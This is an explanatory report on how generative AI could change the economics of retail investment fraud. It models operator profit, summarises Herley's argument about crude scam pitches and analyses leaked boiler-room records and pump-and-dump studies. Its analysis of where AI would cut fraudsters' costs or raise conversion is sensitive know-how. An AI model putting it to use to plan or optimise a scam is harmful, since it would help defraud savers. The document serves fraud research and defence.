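# How generative AI changes the economics and scale of retail investment fraud

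## How investment fraud makes money and where AI could change it

Retail investment fraud takes money from individual savers by selling them investments that are worthless or do not exist. According to the FBI's *Investment Fraud* page, fraudsters promise profit at little or no risk on anything from real estate and penny stocks to cryptocurrency. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, also lists gold, carbon credits, wine and plots of land. Victims send the money themselves, believing they are investing it, and tend to discover the fraud later than victims of other payment scams.

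Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, can do some of the work in these frauds. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write an advert or keep up a conversation. A deepfake, which is AI-made video, image or audio of a real person saying or doing something they didn't, can fake a celebrity endorsement. Whether this makes fraud more profitable depends on what operators spend money on and what limits how much they take in.

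### The main forms

An operator is the person or group that runs a fraud and keeps the profit. Some operators run boiler rooms, which are sales offices (now usually call centres) whose staff press people to buy worthless or non-existent investments. In a pump-and-dump, the operator buys a real but thinly traded share or token, talks up its price and sells to the people who believed the claims. A ramp-and-dump is a pump-and-dump in which the operator grooms victims in private chats, often under the guise of an investment club, and tells them when to buy. In romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, the operator builds a friendship or romance with the victim over weeks before steering them to a fake investment platform.

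Other operators advertise the fake platform directly, without a romance, sometimes as an AI trading robot. The Secret Service's *Avoid Scams* page lists both pump-and-dumps and Ponzi schemes, which pay early investors with later investors' deposits. Recovery scammers contact people who have already lost money and offer to retrieve it for a fee.

### From first contact to laundered money

Most of these frauds follow similar stages, though a pump-and-dump can skip some. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes these stages for cryptocurrency fraud. The operator first reaches people through text messages, adverts, social media or dating apps. Anyone who replies becomes a lead, someone whose contact details the operator can use or sell, and the conversation soon moves to a private messaging app.

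For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, most of them low-level workers and many of them survivors of trafficking. One worker was told to find out a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, rarely answered or kept voicing doubts, and spent weeks or months building trust with the rest.

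The first payment is usually small. The platform displays a profit, and the operator often lets the victim withdraw some money, which costs little and makes the platform look real. The operator then seeks larger payments by presenting an urgent opportunity or offering a loan. When the victim asks to withdraw the balance, the operator invents taxes, fees or an account freeze, collects once more and disappears. To receive the proceeds in a usable form, the operator moves them through chains of cryptocurrency transfers or through mule accounts, which are bank accounts in other people's names.

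British payment data fit this pattern of escalation. In 2025 UK Finance counted 14,893 investment scam cases and 57,213 payments, or about 3.8 payments per case, up from 2.4 in 2020. The mean loss was roughly £14,900, compared with £671 for purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive. This gap largely explains why investment fraudsters can profitably spend weeks talking to a victim and purchase scammers cannot. Losses in investment complaints to the FBI were much higher, averaging about $118,500 per complaint in 2025, but the British and American averages cover different populations. British banks record the cases they handle, while the FBI hears from people who decide to file a complaint, and those with heavy losses may be more likely to do so.

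A victim's final loss can also understate what the operator took. British victims of investment scams got back 48% of the money in 2025, but some of that came from their own banks rather than the receiving accounts, so it didn't reduce what the operator kept.

### The profit equation

These stages fit into a single equation:

profit = N × [p·q·L·(1−m) − a − p·h] − F

The values in the table are invented and don't show how profitable real frauds are. They put the fraud close to break-even, where small changes are easy to see.

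| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | people contacted | 100,000 |
| p | share who reply and become leads | 1% |
| q | conversion rate: share of leads who send money | 2% |
| L | mean loss per paying victim | $10,000 |
| m | share of takings lost to laundering | 30% |
| a | cost per contact | $0.50 |
| h | follow-up cost: spending on one lead until that person pays or the operator gives up | $100 |
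| F | fixed cost, such as the website | $20,000 |

Of 100,000 people contacted, 1,000 reply and 20 pay a total of $200,000. Laundering costs $60,000, which leaves $140,000. The operator has spent $50,000 on contact, $100,000 on follow-up and $20,000 on fixed costs, and so loses $30,000. Follow-up costs a flat $100 per lead, so $98,000 of it was spent on the 980 people who replied but never paid.

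| Change to the invented fraud | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| None | −$30,000 |
| Halve h, to $50 | +$20,000 |
| Raise q by 22%, to 2.44% | about +$800 |
| Double N, to 200,000 | −$40,000 |
| Double N and halve h | +$60,000 |

Before fixed costs, the operator loses ten cents on each contact, so doubling the number of contacts doubles the loss. Once the cost of follow-up falls to $50, each contact earns 40 cents and the same doubling adds $40,000. Reaching more people, for example through cheap translation into ten more languages, therefore helps an operator only if each contact is already profitable.

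The 22% comes from a randomised trial by Ontario's securities regulator, the OSC, reported in *AI-enhanced scams* (2025). Participants put 22% more hypothetical money into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. Strictly, the amount invested corresponds to q and L together, since it depends on both how many people pay and how much they pay. The arithmetic is the same because q and L are multiplied.

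The equation's terms depend on one another, although it treats them as independent. The second 100,000 people may be less receptive than the first, especially if the operator started with the best prospects. Laundering may also fail to keep pace with takings. Mule accounts are in limited supply, as Satyam, Siadati and colleagues point out in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), and when defenders identify and report one, the operator has to pay for another. A sudden rise in victims could therefore raise m. For a pump-and-dump, L must be interpreted differently, because the operator earns money by selling the asset and part of what buyers lose goes to other sellers.

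### Where AI could enter

Uplift is the difference AI makes to a fraud's cost, reach or takings, compared with the same fraud without AI. It can come through three channels: cost (a, h and F), reach (N) and conversion (q). Reach includes people whom the operator could not previously address in their own language. Besides raising q, a more persuasive fraud may also raise p, by drawing more replies, and L, by taking more money from each victim.

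Generative AI can lower some of a fraud's costs more than others. A survivor from a compound in Cambodia told Gressel and colleagues that a replica trading website, including its source code, sold for a little over $200, so an LLM that writes websites would save that operator very little. Sending bulk email was also already cheap. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by researchers at DeepMind, argued that most scams automated the opening message and switched to a human once the target answered, so the saving would come from automating the later exchange. Platforms charge for adverts whoever writes the copy, so an LLM would not remove that cost.

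Follow-up is therefore the obvious place to look for an effect from AI. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten LLMs play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers free furniture but asks the buyer to pay a $70 delivery fee in advance. The same model also played the buyer in each conversation. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

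The experiment differs from investment fraud in two ways. The median successful conversation was over by the third turn, whereas grooming someone for weeks would take far more text, and the targets were software instructed to want the furniture, not savers with $10,000. The 2.5 cents therefore suggests only how low h might go for a short scripted exchange. Squire also notes that token costs, the charges for text that a model reads and writes, still matter to a scammer who holds every conversation with an LLM. The scheme works only if tokens are very cheap (a low h), if most conversations are with people who will pay (a high q), or if the payoff covers the cost of talking to everyone who does not (a high L).

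### Herley's argument about crude pitches

The cost of follow-up also affects what kind of pitch an operator should use. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). Emails about stranded West African fortunes had long been a joke, yet in an online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and another 34% named some other West African country. Scammers could easily have invented a different location, so Herley asked why they kept one that gave the scam away.

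Herley argues that a preposterous story helps the scammer by repelling nearly everyone who would reply but later back out. The first email costs almost nothing to send and the expense begins with the reply, so the scammer loses more on someone who corresponds for a fortnight and then backs out than on someone who deletes the message. Few people still reply, but an unusually large share of them will pay. A more plausible email would bring in more replies and more victims, but the overall profit would be lower.

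He put this formally. Let d be the share of targets who would pay, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of working on one target. Working on everybody is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

so that if 1% of targets would pay, the gain from each must be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. In the invented fraud, the targets that cost real effort are the leads. C is then $100, and G is the $7,000 left after laundering less that $100, so at least 1.4% of leads must pay to cover the follow-up. Add the $50 that it cost to find each lead and the threshold rises to 2.1%, just above the 2% that the operator gets.

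An operator who can even roughly rank prospects by how likely they are to pay should start with the most likely and stop when each further payer comes with more than G/C non-payers, where G is the gain from a payer and C is the cost of pursuing a non-payer. With these numbers, that limit is 69. The rarer payers are, the sooner the operator should stop. Herley considers a scammer whose gain is nine times the cost and who, given a random payer and a random non-payer, can pick out the payer 90% of the time. If 10% of the population would pay, the scammer does best by pursuing about 82% of those payers. If only 1% would pay, the best share falls to 34%, so a tenfold drop in potential payers cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

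Small operators have another reason for caution, because they can run out of money before they find a victim. If each attempt costs $20 and has a one in 1,000 chance of gaining 1,000 times that amount, a scammer has a 37% chance of spending $20,000 on the first 1,000 attempts without finding a victim.

It is less certain how much of this describes real scammers. Herley inferred their motives from the wording of their emails and had no scammer's accounts to check against. Scammers lazily copying old templates would produce much the same wording. The interviews by Gressel and colleagues are better evidence for the underlying logic, since insiders described this triage of leads, and the cost of building trust gives operators a clear motive for it. But romance-baiters screen people in the early conversation. Their opening message, typically a text that pretends to have reached a wrong number,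 is bland and repels nobody. Costly follow-up therefore makes operators screen hard, but they don't have to use a silly email to do it.

### What should change when follow-up becomes cheap

Suppose the operator of the invented fraud tries a subtler pitch. It triples the reply rate to 3%, but it also attracts sceptics, so the conversion rate halves to 1% and the number of paying victims rises from 20 to 30. If following up each lead costs $100, the subtle pitch loses $160,000 and the crude one loses $30,000. If it costs $10, the subtle pitch earns $110,000 and the crude one earns $60,000. The subtle pitch brings in ten more paying victims, worth $70,000 in total after laundering, but also 2,000 more leads to follow up, so it does better only when follow-up costs less than $35 per lead ($70,000 divided by 2,000).

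Schneier and Raghavan (2023) made this argument in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, a few months after ChatGPT came out. They wrote that scams were limited by the labour of persuading people who had replied, and that LLMs would remove that limit. Far more people, they argued, might fall for a flexible, plausible correspondent than for someone claiming to be the king of Nigeria. They offered no measurements, but their forecast follows from Herley's model if LLMs can do the persuading.

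Cheaper follow-up also makes doubtful leads worth keeping, since another week of messages costs little and some of these leads will eventually invest. Poorer victims become worth pursuing too. With the other invented values unchanged and fixed costs excluded, the mean loss must exceed about $10,700 for the fraud to be profitable when follow-up costs $100 per lead, but only about $3,600 when it is free. Cheaper follow-up could therefore bring more victims and a lower average loss. It also makes it easier to survive periods with few or no victims, which helps small operators most. The conversation itself can also screen leads, as *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* anticipated, with software handling the early rounds and a human taking over the promising cases.

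Even free follow-up leaves the cost of contact. At $50 to find each lead, the invented operator still needs 0.7% of them to pay.

Cheap follow-up would also weaken one defence. Scambaiters pose as victims to waste fraudsters' time, and Herley thought that flooding scammers with false prospects could ruin their returns. It would not do so if each wasted conversation cost only a few cents. Baiting can still do damage if the fake victim gets far enough to learn the details of a mule account. Satyam and colleagues modelled this case with software agents on both sides. In their simulations, scamming became unprofitable once baiting agents made up a large enough share of the scammer's contacts.

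None of these changes would prove on its own that fraudsters are using AI. Subtler pitches were already spreading before LLMs could hold a conversation. The 2015 paper *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams*, which discusses Herley's argument, observed that Nigerian scams were becoming more targeted, believable to more people and more lucrative as a result. Some operators may also already have had a low h because they use forced labour. An LLM would save them money only if it cost less than their very low wage bill.

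### How to measure uplift

Researchers can measure what AI adds to a fraud only if they know what the same fraud would have earned without it. Rising losses alone do not show this. British investment scam losses hit a record in 2025, but they also jumped in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and fell in the following two years.

The outcome measured has to be money. Clicks, replies and ratings of trust are easier to collect but can mislead. At $100 per lead, the subtle pitch above tripled the replies and produced 50% more victims, but lost the operator an extra $130,000. Gressel and colleagues compared human and LLM partners by having both chat with the same participants for a week, then measured whether people would install a harmless app. Installing an app resembles the step before a first payment, but the study doesn't show how many of those people would then have sent money, or how much.

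The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports a finding by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis that scam operations with visible links to sellers of AI tools took in about 4.5 times as much money as operations without such links. This compares actual revenue, but the gap may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from which operations buy the tools rather than from the tools themselves. Large, well-run operations may be more likely to buy AI tools, in which case they would have taken in more anyway.

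Random assignment removes that problem. The OSC used it in an experiment with more than 2,000 Canadians, who each divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investment opportunities. People may be freer with pretend money than with their own, and the experiment could not reproduce weeks of grooming or a blocked withdrawal. No ethics board would approve a version that took participants' savings, so to study how much money frauds actually take, researchers depend on court files, seized records and blockchain data from operations whose operators chose whether to use AI.

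## Call-centre investment fraud and what it costs to run

Some of the most detailed accounts of how a boiler room earns and spends its money come from 1.9 terabytes of files that an anonymous source leaked to Swedish Television from two call-centre operations. In March 2025 the broadcaster, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and 32 other media partners published their findings as "Scam Empire". The two operations took at least $275 million from at least 32,000 people, according to the *Scam Empire FAQ* by Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that helped analyse the files. The accounts run from January 2021 to February 2025 and describe centres where people made the calls, so they give an idea of how much labour AI could replace and what that labour was worth.

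### How a boiler room divides the work

The sales method is much older than the fake trading platform. Shover and Coffey (2002), in *The Origins, Pursuits and Careers of Telemarketing Predators*, interviewed 47 people convicted of telemarketing fraud in US federal courts: 22 owners, eight managers and 17 sales agents. Their firms bought "mooch lists" of people who had spare money or had responded to promotions before. Junior agents rang these people with a script, screened out the cautious and the uninterested, and passed anyone promising to a closer, a more experienced and better-paid agent. The best closers, known as reloaders, went back to customers who had already paid and tried to sell to them again.

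Having junior staff do the screening held down the follow-up cost that Herley described, because closers could be very expensive. Only one of the 47 people in the sample reported earning less than $1,000 a week. Most earned $100,000 to $250,000 a year, and five had earned more than $1 million. Nearly half were owners, so ordinary agents probably earned less than this. Staff who left to set up on their own could also ruin an owner's business, because they poached the best sellers and stole the lead lists. One told the researchers he had downloaded every lead in his employer's file.

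Robert Stevenson worked covertly in telephone sales rooms for nine years to write *The Boiler Room and Other Telephone Sales Scams*. He describes experienced pitchmen who were practised at overcoming objections, and staff who could lose their jobs any day. But few employers imposed rigid rules, Shover and Coffey write in *Telemarketing Fraud*, citing Doocy, Shichor and colleagues (2001).

*Telemarketing Predators* (National Institute of Justice, 2005), a short version of the Shover and Coffey study, reported that American police attention was pushing telemarketing fraud into smaller firms and across borders. The online form of call-centre investment fraud developed separately, out of retail currency trading in Cyprus and Israel in the mid-2000s. In 2017 Israel banned binary options, one of the main products sold this way, and many operators moved their call centres to countries such as Ukraine,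 Bulgaria, Georgia and Albania.

### From a web form to a recovery scam

The smaller operation in the leak, A.K. Group, had three offices in Tbilisi, Georgia, and about 85 staff in April 2024. The larger one, which Qurium calls the Sapphire Network, had at least 480 staff in August 2023 and offices in Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus. Reporters found no evidence that the same people controlled both, but the two used similar scripts and some of the same suppliers.

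Both got their victims from affiliates, which are marketing firms that earn a commission on each customer they deliver. The affiliates placed adverts and collected contact details through a web form. Qurium's *The Milking* describes how an opener, or "conversion agent", then called within a day and sometimes within minutes. Working from a script, the opener asked about age, job, salary and investing experience, checked identity documents, helped with passwords and took a first deposit of about $250. About one in 14 people who registered paid the deposit. Agents also dropped people who were unlikely to have money, including a 21-year-old.

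A closer, or "retention agent", took over the next day. Closers kept notes on a victim's hobbies and family, and many stayed in touch for six months or more. They had victims install remote-access software, which let the closer guide each click and see the victim's bank balance. New closers had a "whisperer", a senior colleague who listened in and told them what to say, word for word.

*Scam empire*, OCCRP's main article, reprinted by the European Press Prize, uses call recordings to follow the case of a retired Swedish journalist in her late sixties who needed money for dental work. After she deposited $250, the closer offered her a "risk free" Tesla deal for $2,500. Three days later the platform displayed a balance of $6,288, although nobody had bought any Tesla shares. The closer then helped her apply for loans until she got one for about €9,000, which she sent for a supposed Bitcoin investment.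 When she asked to withdraw the €74,000 she believed she had, she received a notice about suspected money laundering and a demand for another large payment.

A recovery department then contacted some victims. Its agents posed as officials of the Financial Action Task Force or Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, said they had found the stolen money and asked for a deposit to release it. Others posed as a lawyer and asked for 10% of the recoverable sum in advance. A.K. Group also obtained details of people whom other call centres had already defrauded, so a victim's name still had some resale value. Qurium thinks recovery fraud brought in little, because by then most victims had no money left and had grown suspicious.

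Unlike the American rooms, these centres watched their staff closely. Managers recorded calls and screens, ranked agents on leaderboards and gave bonuses, including a Rolex. Top performers in Tbilisi made more than $20,000 in some months, while the average monthly income in Georgia was about $750. Commission could also influence how victims paid. Sales staff at Milton Group, a Kyiv call centre exposed by an earlier leak, earned more when clients paid in cryptocurrency, according to OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center*.

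### What the records put into the profit equation

The Georgian operation received $35.3 million from 6,179 people between May 2022 and February 2025, an average of about $5,700 each. The larger network took about $247 million between January 2021 and December 2024. The Financial Mirror reports that 26,810 people lost money to it, which makes the average about $9,200, close to the hypothetical $10,000 in the profit equation.

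Individual losses vary greatly around these averages, since anyone who paid $250 and stopped counts as a client. Reporters reached 182 clients, and 166 said they had been scammed. Their confirmed losses totalled more than $21 million, an average of at least $126,000 each. People with heavy losses may have been easier to reach or more willing to talk, and figures based on such interviews would greatly overstate what a typical client lost.

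In the equation, the operator pays for every person contacted, but these operators paid affiliates only when a lead made a first deposit. Qurium (2025) puts the price at roughly $1,000, with $1,250 for a Spanish victim and $1,350 for a Canadian. OCCRP found a going rate of about $1,350 for a Swede. The research presentation *Deceptive affiliate marketing* includes a lower commission of $600, offered for a cryptocurrency product called QuantumAI.

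A $250 deposit secured by an opener therefore cost about four times what it brought in, so the business depended on what closers could extract afterwards.

| Term | Larger network, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|
| N and p: people who saw the adverts, and the share who registered | unknown |
| N × p: leads | about 383,000, if 7% of them paid throughout |
| q: conversion rate | about 7% |
| L: mean loss per paying victim | about $9,200 before withdrawals |
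| a ÷ p: cost of finding one lead | about $70 (7% of $1,000) |
| m: share lost to laundering | 10–17% in fees |
| h: follow-up cost per lead | unknown, because the full wage bill is missing |
| F: fixed costs | known only in part |

The laundering fees come from an OCCRP guide to the scammers' suppliers, reposted by mediastreet.ie. Specialist payment providers charged these fees, and the operators may have paid less to move money that victims sent by other routes. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that victims got back $7 million in withdrawals, or 3% of deposits.

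If affiliates were paid $1,000 for each of the 26,810 depositors, they would have received about $27 million, or 11% of takings. This agrees with Qurium's estimate of at least 10%. But Qurium also found at least $11 million in affiliate payments over 12 months, which would be 18% of an average year's takings. The South African newsroom amaBhungane found a larger share at one company in the network, whose marketing payments equalled 60% of its platforms' 2024 deposits. That company may also have been paying for other parts of the network.

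If affiliates took 11%, the network would have had $171 million to $188 million left after withdrawals, affiliates and payment fees. That is about $450 to $490 per lead for wages, offices, software and profit. On these figures, affiliates and payment providers took at least a fifth of all deposits before wages, so Qurium overstates the profit when it describes the 98% of deposits that victims never withdrew as "pure profit".

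Wages are the largest gap in the cost data. AmaBhungane found a report listing some $17 million in headquarters payments, almost a third of it salaries, but the report covers only the central office. Headcounts allow a rough estimate. If the larger network employed 480 people throughout the four years, it took in about $10,700 per employee per month. The equivalent figure for A.K. Group is $12,200. At that headcount, every $1,000 of average monthly pay in the larger network would have cost $23 million over the period, or $60 per lead. At an assumed average of $3,000 a month, wages would total $69 million, or 28% of takings, and h would be about $180. Part of that would be commission, which the operator pays only when money comes in, so in the equation it works more like a laundering fee than like the cost of following up leads who never pay.

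The phone calls cost very little. Qurium's *VoIP Providers serving the Scam Empire* reports at least €1 million in payments for voice services since late 2020, roughly 0.4% of takings. The main expense of calling was staff time. The Georgian files contain more than a million recorded calls, according to The Irish Times' *I'll have to tell my husband I've lost all our money* (2025), and more than 20,000 hours of audio. The average call lasted little more than a minute, which suggests that most were unsuccessful. There were about 160 calls and just over three hours of recorded audio for each paying client. The recordings probably understate the time spent talking, because they amount to only seven hours per employee per month.

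### Where AI could save money

The opener's job looks the easiest to automate. Openers follow a script, ask everyone the same questions and patiently help people with passwords and blurred passport photos. Mistakes also matter less at this stage, because a clumsy call loses a lead rather than a victim who is about to send $50,000. The call trials discussed later address whether software can do the job convincingly over the phone. If it can, it could also keep ringing the 93% of leads who never deposit, at a cost that would no longer depend on wages.

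Generative AI could also reduce the cost of working in several languages. A.K. Group staffed separate German, English, Spanish and Russian desks with young multilingual Georgians, but its agents still had trouble with language. The Swedish victim's opener spoke poor English, and the victim asked her supposedly British closer whether he was really from the UK. Live translation or an altered voice could let a good closer work in any market. An LLM could also replace the whisperer, or brief the closers, who, according to Qurium, began their days looking for something to pitch on the finance website Investopedia. Using an LLM to write scripts would save little, since similar ones already circulated between operations.

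The total saving depends on openers' share of the wage bill, which is unknown. If they accounted for a quarter of the assumed $69 million, replacing them all with free software would save the larger network about $17 million, or 7% of takings. Raising the conversion rate from 7% to 8% would bring in $24 million to $27 million after affiliates and payment fees, though closers would have more people to work on. That estimate is also generous, because the extra depositors would be people who had previously said no and might lose less than the others. Even so, because the network keeps so much of each deposit, AI that persuades slightly better could be worth more than AI that replaces the junior staff.

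### What AI would leave in place

An operator pays the affiliate $1,000 when a victim makes a first deposit, however little the opener's work cost, so better conversion would not reduce the fee per victim. If AI helped every call centre convert more leads, affiliates would earn more from the same adverts, and centres competing for those leads could afford to bid more. Some of the gain might then go to affiliates and, through them, to the platforms that sell the advertising.

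Payment channels are harder still to automate, because banks and payment companies can refuse the business or close accounts, even if AI produces fake invoices faster. AmaBhungane counted more than 200 payment methods across the network's platforms, many of them short-lived. In late 2023 a payment company in Durban withheld R2.8 million from one South African platform after three fraud complaints. A sister platform that lost the same provider switched to the bank accounts of a scrap-metal firm. One of those accounts opened in September, and the bank closed it in early November. The platform had collapsed by the end of the year, very possibly because it could no longer collect deposits.

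Operators also spend money on protecting themselves. The leaked files show polygraph tests for recruits, a private security detail for the man A.K. Group's employees called their boss, and companies registered to proxies. The larger network also kept replacing its brands. In *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network*, Farran and Lozovsky (2025) looked at ten brands that regulators had warned about. Deposits typically fell to almost nothing within months, and another brand took over. LLMs would save little on the replacement websites, which operators could already buy cheaply. In November 2026, police in several countries arrested seven people and shut down more than 100 servers in an operation against a company suspected of supplying fake trading sites to call-centre operators, according to Eurojust's *International investment fraud scheme dismantled* and The Brussels Times'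 *Europol aids fraud crackdown exposing €4m investment scam in 50 countries* (2026).

Fear of prosecution and lawsuits also limits whom call centres target, and translation cannot remove that limit. Qurium found that agents turned away certain nationalities, including Americans and Israelis, probably because of the risk of lawsuits. AI could still make an operation safer for its owners by replacing employees, who might leave with the lead list. An operator with 20 employees also has fewer potential informants than one with 480.

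### AI in the files and in police cases

The Scam Empire reporting documents two minor uses of AI. Agents sent doubtful clients fake passports, some with AI-generated photographs, and reporters found one such passport on the computer of the Swedish victim's closer. In a recorded call from the larger network, an agent told a reluctant woman that an "AI-based system" would trade for her automatically. The first use saved the work of finding a photograph and the second was only a sales pitch, so neither replaced any of the agents making calls.

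In September 2026, Euronews' *Greece* (2026) reported that Greek police had broken up a gang running a different kind of phone fraud, which used AI to clone the voices of victims' relatives and obtain cash. Cloning is useful in that fraud because victims know the real voices. An invented financial adviser has no familiar voice to copy, so the case is weak evidence of what voice cloning would add to a boiler room.

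Claims about AI in investment fraud are often general. Investigate Europe's *Behind the scam*, an investigation of an alleged fraud network, calls AI a potent tool for producing realistic websites, scripts and videos, but this is a comment on the industry as a whole, not a finding from that network's offices.

In the largest recent case, Dutch police said in July 2026 that they had largely dismantled a group with about 20 call centres that made more than €100 million a month, according to *Police break up €100m-a-month investment fraud ring* (Gore-Langton, 2026). More than 700 "employees" had posed as financial advisers and spent weeks or months building trust. In the Netherlands, 550 victims lost €25 million, according to *Police bust criminal network that scammed Dutch out of €25 million* (NL Times, 2026). The monthly total works out at more than €140,000 per employee, over ten times the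 rate in the leaked accounts. AI could explain the gap if it let each agent handle many more victims, but so could richer victims, an undercount of staff or an overestimate of the takings. Only the group's own books and computers could show which explanation is correct.

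## What pump-and-dump touting earned before generative AI

The call-centre operators in the leaked files paid about $70 to find each lead, then paid staff to talk to them. A pump-and-dump can avoid most of that expense. Its victims buy a real share or token through their own broker or exchange account, so the operator doesn't have to take deposits, run a fake platform or answer messages. Herley's reason for repelling doubters, the expense of talking to them, doesn't apply if the operator talks to nobody. Earnings from touting, which means promoting an asset in order to sell it, therefore give some idea of what cheap messages were worth before LLMs.

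### How the trade makes money

A pump-and-dump fails unless other people buy, because in a thinly traded asset, one that few people buy or sell on a normal day, the operator's purchases push the price up and their sales push it back down. Aggarwal and Wu (2006) call this the unravelling problem in *Stock Market Manipulations*.

Suppose a share costs 10 cents, and its price rises by one cent for every 100,000 shares bought and falls by one cent for every 100,000 sold. These figures are invented and leave out trading fees.

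| Step | Shares | Price | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys | 500,000 | rises from 10 to 15 cents | pays $62,500 |
| Readers of the promotion buy | 1,000,000 | rises from 15 to 25 cents | pay $200,000 |
| Operator sells | 500,000 | falls from 25 to 20 cents | receives $112,500 |
| Readers sell | 1,000,000 | falls from 20 to 10 cents | receive $150,000 |

The operator gains the $50,000 that the readers collectively lose. If no readers had bought, the operator would have sold from 15 cents back down to 10 and received the original $62,500. Readers who bought at 15 cents and sold at 20 still made a third on their money, while the unluckiest bought at 25 and sold at 10.

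In this simple market,

profit = k × S × B

where k is the change in price per share traded, S is the number of shares the operator has to sell and B is the number that readers buy. If it took a million shares to move the price by one cent, k would be a tenth as large and the same trades would earn only $5,000. Operators therefore prefer obscure assets. But an obscure asset may also have few shares available and few people willing to buy them, which keeps S and B small.

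### Manipulators the SEC caught

Aggarwal and Wu found 142 cases of share manipulation in the litigation releases of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from January 1990 to October 2001, nearly all of them attempts to raise the price. About 48% involved over-the-counter shares, which trade through dealers instead of on an exchange, and only 2% involved the New York Stock Exchange. Aggarwal and Wu couldn't identify the market in another 30%. Just two cases involved Nasdaq's market for small companies, which had stricter disclosure rules than the over-the-counter markets.

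For the 50 to 60 shares with usable price data, Aggarwal and Wu treated the first half of each manipulation as the buying period and the second half as the selling period. Prices rose by an average of 174% between the two periods and fell by 27% afterwards. The median manipulation lasted 202 days. Prices rose more in the most heavily traded shares, as the unravelling problem would suggest, since a manipulator needs other people to keep buying.

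The SEC alleged that the people behind WAMEX, a New York company that claimed to be planning an electronic trading system, made more than $24 million by selling 6.9 million of its shares. The price had climbed from $1.375 to as much as $22 in about six months. WAMEX's chief executive allegedly took part, along with a promoter who traded the stock at rising prices through accounts in other people's names at a Canadian brokerage. Press releases announced funding, most of which had not arrived. Jonathan Lebed, a teenager in New Jersey, made $800,000 from 11 manipulations, an average of about $73,000 each, by posting on Yahoo Finance message boards.

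Lebed's case shows that one person posting for free could move prices before LLMs could write the posts. The WAMEX group allegedly made 30 times his total from a single stock, but it had company officers and several million shares to work with. Such connections were common in the 142 cases, with brokers taking part in 64% and company insiders in 48%. Accounts in other people's names or wash trades, in which the same people are on both sides of a sale, featured in 40%. The cases include only manipulators whom the SEC caught and pursued, so their profits are a poor guide to what a typical operator earned.

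### What share spam earned

Email let operators tout a share to millions of strangers at once. In *Spam Works*, Frieder and Zittrain (2007) used software to pick out 75,415 likely touts from 1.8 million spam messages, then checked them in batches by hand. They compared the real touts with trading data from January 2004 to July 2005 for Pink Sheets, a quotation service for over-the-counter shares with no meaningful listing standards. The most actively traded share in their sample was a touted one 70% of the time on days with touting, compared with 4% on days without it.

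In the more heavily touted half of the campaigns, someone who bought the day before the emails began and sold on their busiest day gained an average of 4.29% before trading costs. Someone who bought on the busiest day and sold two days after the emails stopped lost about 5.4%. At the 4.29% gain, a spammer who put $1,000 into each of these 420 campaigns would have made $18,018, or $43 per campaign.

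A larger stake would have earned more only if enough people had bought the shares. China World Trade Corp., the most aggressively touted share in the sample, had $36,842 of trading on its heaviest day. If a spammer had sold all of those shares at the average gain of 4.29%, the profit would have been about $1,500. Anyone who had acquired shares for almost nothing long before the campaign could have made far more, and some senders disclosed in their emails that a third party had paid them in money and shares.

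Frieder and Zittrain also used that day's trading to guess at the response rate. They assumed that the average buyer invested $100 and that the spammer had sent 10 million emails, which gives about 36 buyers per million messages. If the average buyer had invested $5,000 instead, the rate would have been less than one per million.

Campaigns with such low response rates could be profitable only if sending was extremely cheap. A campaign of 10 million emails that made $1,500 before sending costs would break even at 0.015 cents per email. Frieder and Zittrain don't estimate the cost per message, but they describe spam as cheap to send and say that spammers had lowered the cost further by using millions of virus-infected home computers. Share touts made up about 15% of all spam at the time, which suggests that they weren't losing money.

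Sending more emails seems to have brought in more trading, but with sharply diminishing returns. Frieder and Zittrain sorted the days on which each share was touted into fifths by the number of messages in their archive. The top fifth averaged 31 messages and $3,439 of trading a day, while the bottom fifth had one message and $1,485. The archive only roughly reflects how many emails spammers sent, and the shares differed too, so these figures don't measure how much trading another million emails would have brought in.

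Other researchers found similar reactions in data from 2005. Böhme and Holz (2006), in *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets*, studied 7,606 emails touting 111 shares. Trading increased, and the shares earned returns beyond what the market would explain, but these disappeared within four days. Hanke and Hauser, in *On the effects of stock spam e-mails*, found effects on returns, trading volume and volatility. Spammers don't publish their accounts, so all of these estimates come from market data, and none shows a spammer's actual profit.

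### Who bought and what they lost

Market prices also can't show who bought the shares or how long they held them. *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (Leuz, Meyer and colleagues, 2017) compares the trading records of about 113,000 customers of a German online bank with 470 pump-and-dumps between 2002 and January 2015. The researchers found these cases in the files of BaFin, the German financial regulator, and by searching websites and forums themselves.

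Nearly 8% of the customers, 8,584 people, bought a touted share within 60 days of the start of a campaign. The researchers couldn't see who had received the promotion, so some of these purchases might have been coincidental. But buying jumped when the promotion started, while the price did not. Customers also showed no such interest in untouted shares whose prices had been rising in much the same way. The promotion therefore seems to have brought in most of the extra buyers.

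The average investor put €6,449 into a touted share, about 11% of their portfolio. The average purchase lost 28% relative to the market, and the average investor in a campaign lost €1,234. The call centres whose records leaked took far more from each client, between $5,700 and $9,200 on average. One reason is that investors can usually still sell a touted share for something, whereas they lose most of the money they send to a fake platform.

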